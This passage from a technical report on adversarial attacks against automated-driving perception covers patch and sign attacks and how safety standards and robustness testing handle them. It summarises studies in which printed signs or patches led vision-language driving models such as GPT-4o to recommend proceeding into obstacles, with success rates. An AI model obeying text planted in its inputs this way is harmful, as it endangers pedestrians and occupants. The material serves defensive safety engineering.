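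The result is weaker for newer sensors that mark their pulses to recognise them. A modified attack worked every time against such a sensor, but only until the vehicle was 40 metres away. Given the braking distance the researchers used, a vehicle that regained its view at that point and reacted at once could still stop. The tests also assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height.

Sato and colleagues then ran a removal attack on a vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, and the vehicle crashed into a mock car. For safety, they ran this test at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. They have therefore demonstrated attacks at high speed and attacks on a complete driving system, but not both in the same test.

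### Driving systems built on vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model describes the scene and recommends an action such as braking, so an attacker can target the recommendation directly.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three openly available models in a driving simulator. In one scene, a vehicle approaches a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walks across, and a patch of about one square metre fills the advertising panel of a bus shelter. In the other, a billboard steers a vehicle on a motorway towards a concrete barrier. The researchers had no access to the models' internals and used about 6,000 queries per patch.

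The models recommended the unsafe action in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames without a patch and in 73.5% to 76.0% with one. One model, Dolphins, mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without the patch and 21.2% with it. These figures are for recommendations in single frames, not collisions.

Burbano and colleagues used a readable sign instead of an abstract pattern. A program searched for the wording and appearance that worked best across many images of a scene, and the team printed the result. They tested it on a small robot vehicle with another robot blocking its path. GPT-4o, a commercial VLM, told the vehicle to proceed in about 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside it. One of its answers mentioned a possible collision but still told the vehicle to proceed, giving the sign as the reason. The sign had less effect on InternVL, an open model,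 whose rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42% respectively. Neither model was trained specifically for driving, so the figures may not apply to a model that a carmaker has adapted.

Attacks with readable signs also require less expertise. In a separate test on street images, a plain black-and-white sign with well-chosen words succeeded against GPT-4o in 66% of cases, compared with 84% when the sign's appearance was also optimised.

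### Does laboratory success predict harm on the road?

Wang and colleagues found that research results greatly overstated the danger to commercial cars. Fernandez and colleagues argue that the usual safeguards would not stop their patches. The two groups disagree mostly about how long an attack has to last and whether attacks last that long.

Most driving software tracks objects over time and keeps a lost object in memory, typically for three seconds at most. Fernandez and colleagues found that their patches worked for 6 to 8 frames in a row, sampled half a second apart, and concluded that a filter requiring agreement across 3 to 5 frames would not stop them. They inferred this from the length of the runs and did not test a filter. The runs also matter for the calculation above, which treated each moment as independent. If a patch that works once tends to keep working, the chance of hiding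 an object for the whole approach is much higher than 0.9¹⁰.

Tracking could nevertheless have defeated this attack, because the patch failed when the vehicle was more than 30 metres away. A vehicle that detected the pedestrian at that distance and remembered her for three seconds would travel 25 metres in that time at 30 km/h, which is enough distance to brake to a stop. The long memory that Wang and colleagues found offers less help in the braking example because pedestrians, unlike signs, move.

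Combining sensors also makes attacks harder. *SoK* (2025), a review that follows sensor attacks through to their effect on the vehicle, finds that erasing an object from the LiDAR data leads to a collision only if the driving software gives LiDAR the most weight and the attack runs almost without interruption. A braking function that relies on one camera lacks the protection of other sensors.

Distance and lighting remain the weakest part of the laboratory evidence. Fernandez and colleagues optimised their patches for brightness changes of only 10% either way, far less than the difference between noon and dusk, and left closed-course tests to future work. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises earlier attacks on vision-language driving models because most were digital and sensitive to their surroundings. But attackers can make attacks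 less sensitive by optimising for many views. In a simulated drone landing, Burbano and colleagues found that a sign optimised for a single view succeeded in 84% of cases on that view but only 48% on new scenes. A sign optimised for many views succeeded in 73% of cases on those views and 71% on new scenes.

The tests on commercial cars, by contrast, understate feasibility, because Wang and colleagues used attacks designed on public models and did not adapt them to the cars. An attacker who owned the vulnerable car could have tried the six stickers for its stop-sign function and found one that worked by the fifth at the latest. A security team should therefore not use the 6.67% average in a TARA for that car. Under the standard's example rule, the most feasible attack path determines the rating, and here that path succeeded in three runs out of three.

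### Where the score fits badly

The window of opportunity is hard to rate when the attacker never touches the vehicle. Breier and Hou assign 0 points to an owner or somebody with a spare unit, and 10 to a stranger who needs access to another person's car. An attacker who uses a patch is also a stranger, but needs only a place to hang a poster. The patch that took one month to develop scored 14 points (medium feasibility) with an unlimited window, but would score 24 (low feasibility) with 10 points for a difficult window. Breier and Hou cite industry engineers who report that analysts interpret this factor very differently from one another, and a second group who found that it does not separate remote from physical attacks.

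The score for knowledge of the item depends on whether a patch transfers between models. The one-month patch gains 7 points and drops to low feasibility if the attacker needs the detector's confidential weights, but gains none if a public model is a good enough substitute. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) made a patch for each of the three VLMs and tested it on the other two, with five simulated runs per pair. At the crossing, the transferred patches succeeded in 58% to 72% of frames.

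The paper reports a transfer rate of 73% to 91%, defined as the success rate on the new model divided by the success rate on the original one. One figure doesn't fit this definition. The patch made for LeapVAD succeeded in 71.7% of frames on LeapVAD and 72.1% on OmniDrive, which is a transfer rate of about 101%, but the paper gives 85%. The corrected figure is stronger evidence that patches transfer between models. However, 28 of 30 combinations failed to transfer to commercial cars, so a team cannot assume that an attacker needs only "public" knowledge without testing its own detector.

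The score also does not account for how many vehicles an attack affects, and neither do the impact classes. A LiDAR spoofer has to follow one vehicle at a time, while a poster can affect every passing car with a vulnerable model for as long as it stays up. A fatal collision is classed as severe in both cases.

The score also does not include a success rate. Burbano and colleagues' printed signs take about the same effort against either model, but they succeeded about twice as often against one as against the other. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) rates 35 papers on camera attacks with the standard's scales. This shows that analysts can apply the scales to perception, but the result combines only impact and feasibility. According to Breier and Hou, an earlier study by Schröder and Breier of machine learning models in automated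 driving measured damage and effort separately and concluded that no single value can express the effort.

ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, show how far one factor can move a rating. Their attack targets the network inside the vehicle, not its perception. The attacker records normal traffic, learns to predict the signal for the vehicle's position in its lane, and shifts that signal gradually, so that each value still looks plausible. In a simulated lane change at 20 km/h, the vehicle ended up 1.25 metres off course, beyond the half-lane width of 0.9 metres. None of the seven monitors raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of samples, against 1% in normal operation.

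An attacker with the confidential design data achieved almost the same result as one using recorded traffic. The attack with design data scores 21 points, which is low feasibility, while the attack with recorded traffic scores 8, which is high. If the impact is severe, this difference raises the risk value from 3 to 5. ud din and Ahmed conclude that assuming an attacker needs inside knowledge can make an attack look much less feasible than it is. A security team could make the same mistake with a patch by assuming that the attacker needs the original weights.

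They also note that the risk value does not reflect whether monitors detect the attack. Four cruder attacks, which the monitors mostly detected, also received a 5. They propose multiplying the product of impact and feasibility by the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses. This gives the stealthy attack a value of 4.91 and the cruder ones values between 1.00 and 2.35.

The proposal, which is not part of the standard, assumes that the vehicle responds to an alarm in time. One crude attack sent random values and pushed the simulated vehicle almost 25 metres off course, even though the best monitor raised an alarm on 99.9% of samples. The attack's adjusted risk is 1.01, close to the minimum, although an alarm alone would not have kept the vehicle on the road.

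## Which safety standards cover adversarial inputs

In the braking example, an adversarial patch beside a crossing could cause the vehicle to hit a pedestrian by hiding her from the detector. The collision could be classified as a malfunction under ISO 26262, a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, or an attack under ISO/SAE 21434. A functional insufficiency is a limit of a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has failed. The classification determines which team is responsible for the weakness and what evidence that team needs before the vehicle goes on sale.

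### The case for a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. If a vehicle has an ASIL D safety goal of braking for pedestrians, it violates that goal whenever it fails to brake for one, whatever the cause. A machine learning model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs also resembles a systematic failure. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults.

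The argument against this reading is that no component is faulty, since the camera, the processor and the software all work as designed. ISO explains that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality is safe and deals with faults that make the system deviate from it. Running the same network on two processors and comparing the results would reveal no difference, because both would miss the pedestrian, and replacing the camera unit would not help either. A functional safety engineer can therefore reasonably leave the event to ISO 21448.

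### The case for a functional insufficiency

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers systems that can behave dangerously without a fault, especially those that must understand their surroundings. In its causal model, a triggering condition in the scene activates a functional insufficiency, which leads the system to behave hazardously.

ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception. The patch fits the same model, because ISO's definition of a triggering condition does not depend on who created the condition or why. The printed panel is the triggering condition, the detector's sensitivity to the pattern is the insufficiency, and the failure to brake is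 the hazardous behaviour.

The introduction to ISO 21448 supports this reading. It lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as a possible cause of hazardous behaviour, and describes such causes as particularly relevant to machine learning.

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. An ISO table matches causes of hazardous events with the standards that cover them. It assigns "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to ISO 21448 and attacks that exploit vehicle security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. An adversarial patch fits both rows because an outsider uses it to exploit a weakness inside the system.

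ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising a driver-assistance system. But ISO's definition of misuse excludes deliberate alterations and any use of the system with the intention to cause harm. A person who puts up an adversarial patch intends harm and is not using the system at all, so a SOTIF engineer can leave the attack to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard.

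### The case for an attack

An adversarial patch is a deliberate attack, so ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, seems the obvious one to cover it. It is also the only one of the three standards with a method for rating an attacker's effort.

The tests that ISO 21448 suggests would probably miss vulnerability to adversarial inputs. A SOTIF team sets an acceptance criterion, such as ISO's example of one accident per X km, derived from traffic statistics. It then sets a validation target to show that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. A test vehicle would almost never encounter an adversarial patch on such a run.

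The argument against this reading is that the attacker never entered the vehicle's electronics. The ISO/SAE standard covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, including their components and interfaces, but the attacker changed only a wall beside the road. A tester who searched the vehicle's networks for a way in would not find this weakness. A security engineer could conclude that the detector simply performs badly in an unusual scene, a problem that ISO 21448 covers.

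This is the weakest of the three reasons for leaving the event to another standard. A camera is an interface with the street, and the attack enters through it as light. The combined workflow by Pavlitska and colleagues includes perception outputs among the assets, and a sticker on a vehicle threatens their integrity without any intrusion. Still, the three reasons together allow each team to leave the adversarial patch to another, so the event can end up with no team responsible for it.

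### An attack on a functional insufficiency

The three readings are compatible because they describe different parts of the same event. The safety goal the vehicle violated comes from ISO 26262. The detector's weakness is a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, and deliberately exploiting it is an attack under ISO/SAE 21434. An adversarial input is therefore most usefully classified as an attack that exploits a functional insufficiency. The SOTIF team would be responsible for the weakness, and the security team for estimating how easily somebody could exploit it.

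One reason to keep the weakness with the SOTIF team is that the vehicle cannot detect intent. An ordinary advertisement with an unlucky pattern might also suppress a detection, and the camera images would look much the same as in an attack. If a manufacturer receives a report of a missed pedestrian beside a poster, its engineers may not know for weeks whether anyone meant harm, but they need to investigate and correct the detector either way.

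ISO 21448 requires the team to evaluate known hazardous scenarios as well as look for unknown ones. Researchers have published sticker attacks on road signs since 2018, so a manufacturer can no longer treat a printed pattern as an unknown scenario. A manufacturer that excluded the scenario because the attacker acts deliberately would knowingly sell a vehicle with an unevaluated hazard.

The security team is still needed because SOTIF evidence mostly concerns how often conditions occur in traffic, not how easily somebody can create them.

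When the safety and cybersecurity teams share responsibility, each may assume that the other has dealt with the patch. ISO 26262 requires the teams to communicate but does not assign responsibility for a weakness that concerns both, so the manufacturer has to assign it.

Pavlitska and colleagues compared how the standards cover five limitations of neural networks. They judge that ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 both cover a lack of robustness and that ISO 26262 covers none of the five. They also write that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. This could be misleading for ISO 21448, because its introduction mentions machine learning and its table of causes lists AI-based algorithms.

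### Requirements and guidance

Newer documents deal with AI and automated driving directly, but they differ in how much they require of manufacturers. An International Standard, a technical specification (TS) and a publicly available specification (PAS) can all contain requirements, which a manufacturer must meet to claim conformity. Technical reports (TRs) and informative annexes in any type of document contain only information.

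### ISO/IEC TR 5469

The most detailed text on malicious inputs is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers AI in safety functions across all industries. India has adopted it without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Clause 8.5 separates two types of malicious input:

- Inputs that break the software that processes them. An example is a buffer overflow, in which an input too long for its reserved memory overwrites the data next to it. ISO and IEC leave these to ordinary IT security standards.
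- Inputs that make an AI model compute a wrong output while the software runs correctly. For these, ISO and IEC conclude that best practices and existing standards for non-AI systems are not sufficient.

The patch is an input of the second type. For such inputs, the clause recommends that developers evaluate the effect on functional safety before deciding how much protection is appropriate. The evaluation should include the camera and any image processing before the model, because both affect whether an attack works in practice. It should also consider who could attack and who could be hurt. Developers may sometimes omit protection if the only possible victims are the attackers, but not in the braking example, where the victim is a pedestrian uninvolved in the attack.

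The clause describes practical attacks as very likely, because adversarial inputs often work on several models and many trained models are publicly available. In tests by Wang and colleagues, most of the published attacks did not transfer to commercial cars, which weakens this argument.

Clause 8.5 also covers countermeasures and reports where they have failed. One is adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled adversarial inputs to the training data. Others try to remove the attacker's changes from the image before the model processes it, and the clause cites cases in which two of these, MagNet and Defense-GAN, failed. Another group of defences changes the image at random, for instance by resizing it. For this group, the clause recommends testing with an attack that optimises the adversarial input over many random changes so that it survives them, which amounts to testing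 against an adaptive attacker.

Three notes limit the clause. One restricts the report to achieving functional safety in the presence of an AI-specific security threat and excludes how to control the malicious action itself. In the braking example, the report therefore applies to whether the vehicle still brakes, but not to how the manufacturer could stop people from hanging patches.

The other two notes state that properties that protect against malicious inputs "are contradictory to" those that ensure functional safety. They leave the conflict to a higher-level assessment of the system and give no example. Training a detector to resist attacks can lower its accuracy on ordinary images, but the notes overgeneralize. The same clause points out that hardware failures and noise can also shift a model's output considerably, so a detector that is less sensitive to small changes could be safer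 even if nobody attacks it.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains no requirements. The testing and certification company Nemko points out that compliance with the report is neither mandatory nor certifiable.

### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the document closest to the braking example. It covers AI that performs a safety-related function in a vehicle and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctioning behaviour and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, but its introduction has no equivalent statement about attacks.

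A table in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 explains how it relates to five other publications: the AI vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989, ISO/IEC TR 5469, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083. The table omits ISO/SAE 21434. A draft from August 2024 listed the same five, so the omission was not a late editing error.

The omission matters because ISO/PAS 8800 does not include its own risk analysis. ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or standards such as ISO/TS 5083, and the AI team starts from the results. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises what ISO recommends as the basis for AI safety requirements:

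- functional requirements;
- safety requirements allocated to the AI system;
- definitions of the input space, meaning the range of inputs that the system must handle;
- AI safety properties;
- safety analyses of the AI system;
- functional insufficiencies found during operation.

This list does not include a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The result of a TARA can still reach the AI team if the safety team turns it into a vehicle-level safety requirement and allocates it to the detector. For example, if the security team reports that a published adversarial patch works against the detector, the safety team could require the detector to find pedestrians near such patches. The two teams would have to think of this themselves, since the list does not mention it.

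The AI safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800 could also bring adversarial patches within its scope. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the properties it assigns to models include robustness, generalisation capability, reliability and predictability. The standard uses the AI definitions in ISO/IEC 22989 unless they conflict with safety terms. ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, and resilience as its ability to recover quickly after an incident.

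Read literally, "any circumstances" includes an adversarial patch. But a developer cannot test a detector under every circumstance, so the property is useful only once someone specifies which input changes the detector must withstand. Resilience offers little protection at the crossing, because a detector that recovers a few seconds later may have already missed the pedestrian.

A team that defines the input space as ordinary street scenes in daylight and rain can argue that a computed pattern, such as an adversarial patch, lies outside it. The robustness property does apply to the patch if the definition includes any printed panel that may lawfully hang beside a road. This choice could affect the result more than the wording of the property.

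ISO acknowledges that it cannot set detailed requirements for AI in vehicles because the applications vary too much and the technology is changing quickly, so it focuses on helping each project build an assurance argument. Pavlitska and colleagues consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, and list redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation among its recommended measures. Data augmentation adds altered copies of images to the training data. This prepares a detector for variations the developers anticipated, such as blur or darkness, but ordinary augmentation does not search for the most damaging pattern as an attacker would.

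Annex G of the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists architecture and development measures, including a heading for "robust learning". The annex is informative in both the draft and the published edition, as is Annex D on safety-related properties. A manufacturer can therefore conform to ISO/PAS 8800 without using the measures in Annex G, as long as its assurance argument is convincing without them. The specification's first three-year term ends in December 2027.

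### ISO/TS 5083

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers vehicles with level 3 or 4 automation, so it applies directly to the braking example. It replaced a 2020 technical report, and ISO lists connections to cybersecurity among the main changes. According to its scope, it "outlines cybersecurity considerations".

ISO/TS 5083 does not make ISO/SAE 21434 binding, because it has no normative references, which are documents that a user must also apply. Its clause on operation covers safety-related cybersecurity monitoring, but in the general part, separate from the requirements and recommendations. The annex on AI, which applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, is informative.

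Monitoring would help against a patch that stays up for days, because repeated late braking or near misses at one crossing could alert the manufacturer. It would not protect the first pedestrians the patch endangers, and it works only if the vehicles record what they failed to detect. ISO marked the specification for revision in December 2025, about eight months after publication.

### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it names adversarial vulnerabilities and non-determinism as challenges of neural networks and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously. None of the other safety documents considered here links adversarial inputs to an obligation as clearly.

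A developer has to address adversarial inputs in the safety argument, but still has to decide which attacks to test and what result is acceptable. In the braking example, the developer could not leave adversarial patches out of the safety case on the grounds that they are a security matter. But two developers could justify their detectors with very different tests, and an assessor would have to judge whether each justification is good enough.

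### The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 series

ISO and IEC are developing a successor to ISO/IEC TR 5469 that will include requirements. It began as a single specification, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, whose scope included "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system". On 6 May 2024, ISO and IEC deleted that project and registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which contains the requirements. Part 2 provides guidance, and Part 3 gives application examples.

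*New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, includes the sentence on security threats in the proposed scope of Part 2. Another BSI proposal from the series has the same sentence and a note that the scope had not changed from the original project. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project entry that began in February 2025, summarises Part 1 without mentioning security. If the final documents follow these summaries, the guidance will cover attacks but the requirements will not. The summaries are short, however, and Part 1 could still include a requirement on attacks.

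The ISO/IEC series *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is not yet in force. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and drafts at this early stage usually change further.

### Comparison of the documents

The table includes ISO/SAE 21434 for comparison, although it is a cybersecurity standard.

| Document | Status | Does it mention attacks? | Does it require anything about them? |
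|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | International Standard, 2018; under revision | Yes, as cybersecurity issues that can affect safety | Only communication between the safety and cybersecurity teams |
| ISO 21448 | International Standard, 2022; under review | Yes, to exclude them and refer to ISO/SAE 21434 | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | International Standard, 2021 | Yes, as its main subject | Yes, risk assessment and treatment, but no risk threshold and no specific technology |
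| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, 2024 | Yes, in detail, including physical stickers | No, because all of it is informative |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, 2024 | Robustness is a safety property; the introduction does not mention attacks | An assurance argument for AI safety; robust learning is in an informative annex |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Technical specification, 2025; marked for revision | Yes, as cybersecurity considerations | Cybersecurity monitoring is in the general text, outside the requirements |
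| UL 4600 | US standard | Yes, as adversarial vulnerabilities of neural networks | Rigorous justification of safety claims, but no set level of robustness |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Draft; comments on Part 3 closed in April 2026 | Yes, in the proposed scope of the guidance part | Nothing in force yet |

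## Writing a robustness requirement that can be verified

None of the road vehicle standards sets a level of robustness for a learned component, so the manufacturer in the braking example has to write its own requirement. A first attempt might be "the pedestrian detector shall be robust to adversarial inputs". It would be hard to show that a detector fails this requirement. The supplier could object that a printed panel that hid a pedestrian from the detector was unrealistically large, or claim to comply because the detector withstood a single weak attack.

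### From the safety goal to a testable requirement

The safety goal is that the vehicle brakes in time for any person in its path. The table shows a detector requirement derived from this goal, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | Requirement in the braking example |
|---|---|
| Function | Report a pedestrian in the vehicle's path in three consecutive frames before the vehicle is 25 m away |
| Operating conditions | Town streets in one named country, up to 50 km/h, daylight or dusk, dry or rain; pedestrian at least 1 m tall and in full view |
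| Threat model | One flat printed panel of up to 1 m² beside the road, not covering the pedestrian; the attacker knows the weights, cannot touch the vehicle and wants the detector to miss the pedestrian |
| Metric | Robust accuracy per approach: the share of approaches in which the detector performs its function despite the worst panel |
| Threshold | At least 99% |
| Test method | 300 approaches sampled from the operating conditions, with a panel optimised for each; a single miss fails the detector |

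The 25 m limit is based on the vehicle's braking distance. At 50 km/h the vehicle covers 13.9 metres per second. It needs about 14 m to stop at a deceleration of 7 m/s², plus 7 m if half a second passes before the brakes act, which leaves a margin of about 4 m. The planning software waits for three frames so that one false detection does not trigger braking. At ten frames per second, the detector gets about ten chances while the vehicle drives from 40 m to 25 m.

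The operating conditions include the country because learned components often perform worse abroad. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that, without any attack, one traffic-sign network correctly classified 96.45% of German test signs but only 81.50% of Chinese ones.

The threat model should come from the TARA, where the security team has already worked out what an attacker can do. The panel here is as large as the one that Fernandez and colleagues placed in a bus shelter. Assuming that the attacker knows the weights is cautious, but patches sometimes transfer between models, and relying on secrecy would mean keeping the weights secret for as long as the vehicle is on the road.

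The threshold is the hardest part to justify, because neither the ASIL nor the risk value determines it. The team has to argue for the number it chooses, for instance by showing what the other sensors can catch.

The sample size of 300 approaches follows from the 99% threshold. If the detector's robust accuracy against the test panels were below 99%, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 approaches without a miss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. This calculation accounts for chance in the selection of approaches, but not for the possibility that the tester made poor panels.

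Two terms from security testing help to check whether a test method is complete. A *test oracle* is the rule for deciding whether a test case passed, and an *adequacy criterion* determines when the tester may stop. Both terms appear in TR 104 066, a report on security testing of AI from the European standards body ETSI. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov et al., 2026) summarises the report. In the braking example, the oracle is the three-frame rule, and the criterion is 300 approaches and a fixed amount of computing time for each panel.

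### What the attacker may change

Most research on robustness uses a *norm-bounded* threat model, in which the attacker adds a change *δ* to the image *x* and a norm limits the size of *δ*. Each pixel has three colour values, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every value in the image by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on it allows a large change to a few values or a tiny change to many.

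In a *patch* threat model, the attacker may replace a limited area of the image *x* with any pattern *p*. The altered image is (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*, where the mask *m* is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere.

A *physical transformation* model describes the changes in a scene, such as distance, viewing angle or light, under which an attacker's printed pattern has to keep working. Researchers also use such transformations without an attacker. In one benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, the camera moves by a distance such as 0.01 mm, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond, and the network has to keep recognising an indoor object.

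A norm-bounded requirement does not cover the panel in the braking example. Suppose the camera has 1920 × 1080 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 60°. At a distance of 30 m, a panel one metre square fills about 55 × 55 pixels, or 0.15% of the image. If the pattern changes the colour values there by an average of 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, the L∞ norm of the change is at least about 16 times the usual limit of 8/255, and the L2 norm is at least about 48. A detector could meet a strict norm-bounded requirement and still miss the pedestrian beside the panel.

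### Testing with attacks

The simplest way to measure robust accuracy is to attack the detector. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step search for evasion attacks described earlier. Testers run it many times from different random starting points, because a single run can get stuck. Ladner and colleagues report that, for one set of benchmark problems, the developers discarded every image on which PGD succeeded within 100 steps and 1,000 restarts.

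An attack-based test gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose the detector handles 980 of 1,000 approaches without an attack, and PGD defeats it in 300 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 68%. If a different attack succeeds in 100 of the remaining 680, the bound drops to 58%. Further attacks can only lower the bound, and the tester cannot tell from the results by how much.

Some defences make the bound misleadingly high by interfering with the gradient. If the detector rounds pixel values to a few levels before processing them, a small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so PGD has no direction to follow. The weakness is still there. An adaptive attacker replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation, or computes the attack on a copy of the model without it. A test plan should therefore require attacks designed for the specific defence, and it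 can include two checks on the attacks themselves:

- With no limit on the change, robust accuracy has to fall to zero, since the attacker could paint the pedestrian out of the image. If it does not, the attack is faulty.
- An attack that uses the weights should do at least as well as one that sees only the outputs. If it does worse, something is probably blocking the gradient.

In a competition, a basic tool that searches with PGD found 33 violations on 200 problems with small image classifiers, as many as the winning tool. But the competition also includes artificial problems with violations hidden where PGD is unlikely to find them, so a failed search does not prove that no violation exists.

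### Proving that no attack exists

Formal verification can provide that proof for a precisely defined set of inputs. The verifier starts with the permitted range of every pixel value and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest pedestrian score it calculates is still above the braking threshold, no permitted input can make the network miss the pedestrian.

The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones. Suppose two neurons each copy a value between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third neuron subtracts one copy from the other. The difference is always zero, but a verifier that tracks only ranges gets −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up from layer to layer until the final ranges are useless.

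Stronger verifiers keep track of how neurons depend on one another and split the problem into cases. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, the verifier examines each case separately. Thirty such neurons can lead to more than a billion combinations, so verifiers often run out of time.

The 200 problems above came from networks that sort 32 × 32 pixel images into 100 classes. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 127 properties, found counterexamples to 33 and left 40 undecided, so between 63.5% and 83.5% of the properties hold. An attack alone would have given only the upper bound, and the basic tool proved none of the properties. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and removed the easiest cases, so these percentages do not measure the networks' robust accuracy.

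More computing time narrows the gap slowly. Kaulen, who set another of the benchmarks, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On the worst network, 1,433 images reached the limit without an answer, after more than 16 days of computation in total.

Verifiers also contain errors. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, the tool in fourth place, and one from α,β-CROWN. Rounding is one source of error, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact when it runs with limited precision. The organisers want tools to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a manufacturer that relies on a verifier in a safety argument also needs evidence that the verifier is sound.

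### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large for formal verification. The developer adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. If the most common answer has probability *p*A and the runner-up *p*B, no change smaller than *R* in the L2 norm can alter the result, where

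*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, it gives 2.326 and −2.326. With *σ* = 0.5, *R* = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap, which limits how many copies can be classified differently. In the worst case, *p*A falls to Φ(2.326 − ‖*δ*‖/0.5), where ‖*δ*‖ is the L2 norm of the change. When ‖*δ*‖ reaches 1.16, this worst-case value is 50%, and the second most likely class is then as likely as the first.

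A radius of 1.16 is small for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. A change of that size spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values alters each value by less than one step in 255. Concentrated on a square of 10 × 10 pixels, it alters each value by about 17 steps. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, which exceeds the radius. The panel at the crossing has a norm of about 48, more than 40 times the certified radius.

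The formula applies to classifiers, so to use it for a detector, a developer has to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a given area contains a pedestrian box with a score above the threshold. The developer also has to estimate *p*A by sampling. If the network gives the same answer for all 688 noisy copies of a frame, *p*A is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. At ten frames per second, this requires 6,880 network runs per second. Using 100,000 copies per frame would raise the largest possible radius only to about 1.9. A larger *σ* also extends the radius, but it lowers the network's nominal accuracy because the images become mostly noise.

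The guarantee covers only the smoothed detector. If the manufacturer certifies that version but installs the original network to save computing time, the certificate does not apply to the vehicle.

### How large the verified networks are

The largest perception network in the 2025 and 2026 editions of the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, and the properties to be checked allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists it in the extended track, which is for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted for. In 2026 it moved to the regular track. Inclusion in the competition does not mean that a tool proved anything about the network, and a counterexample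 earns as many points as a proof.

The proof counts above are for much smaller networks, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. One benchmark consists of two image classifiers that are transformers, a type of network common in newer perception systems. They have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their developers reduced the number of layers to make verification easier.

The closest match to the braking example is an object detector based on YOLOv2, with most of the network replaced by a much smaller one. A property holds if, for every permitted change, at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence. The images are 52 × 52 pixels, so with a 60° field of view, a person 1.7 m tall and 25 m away would be about three pixels high.

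Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof of robustness, is also far below the 99% in the table. Ladner and colleagues give the following results for networks trained specifically to be easy to certify:

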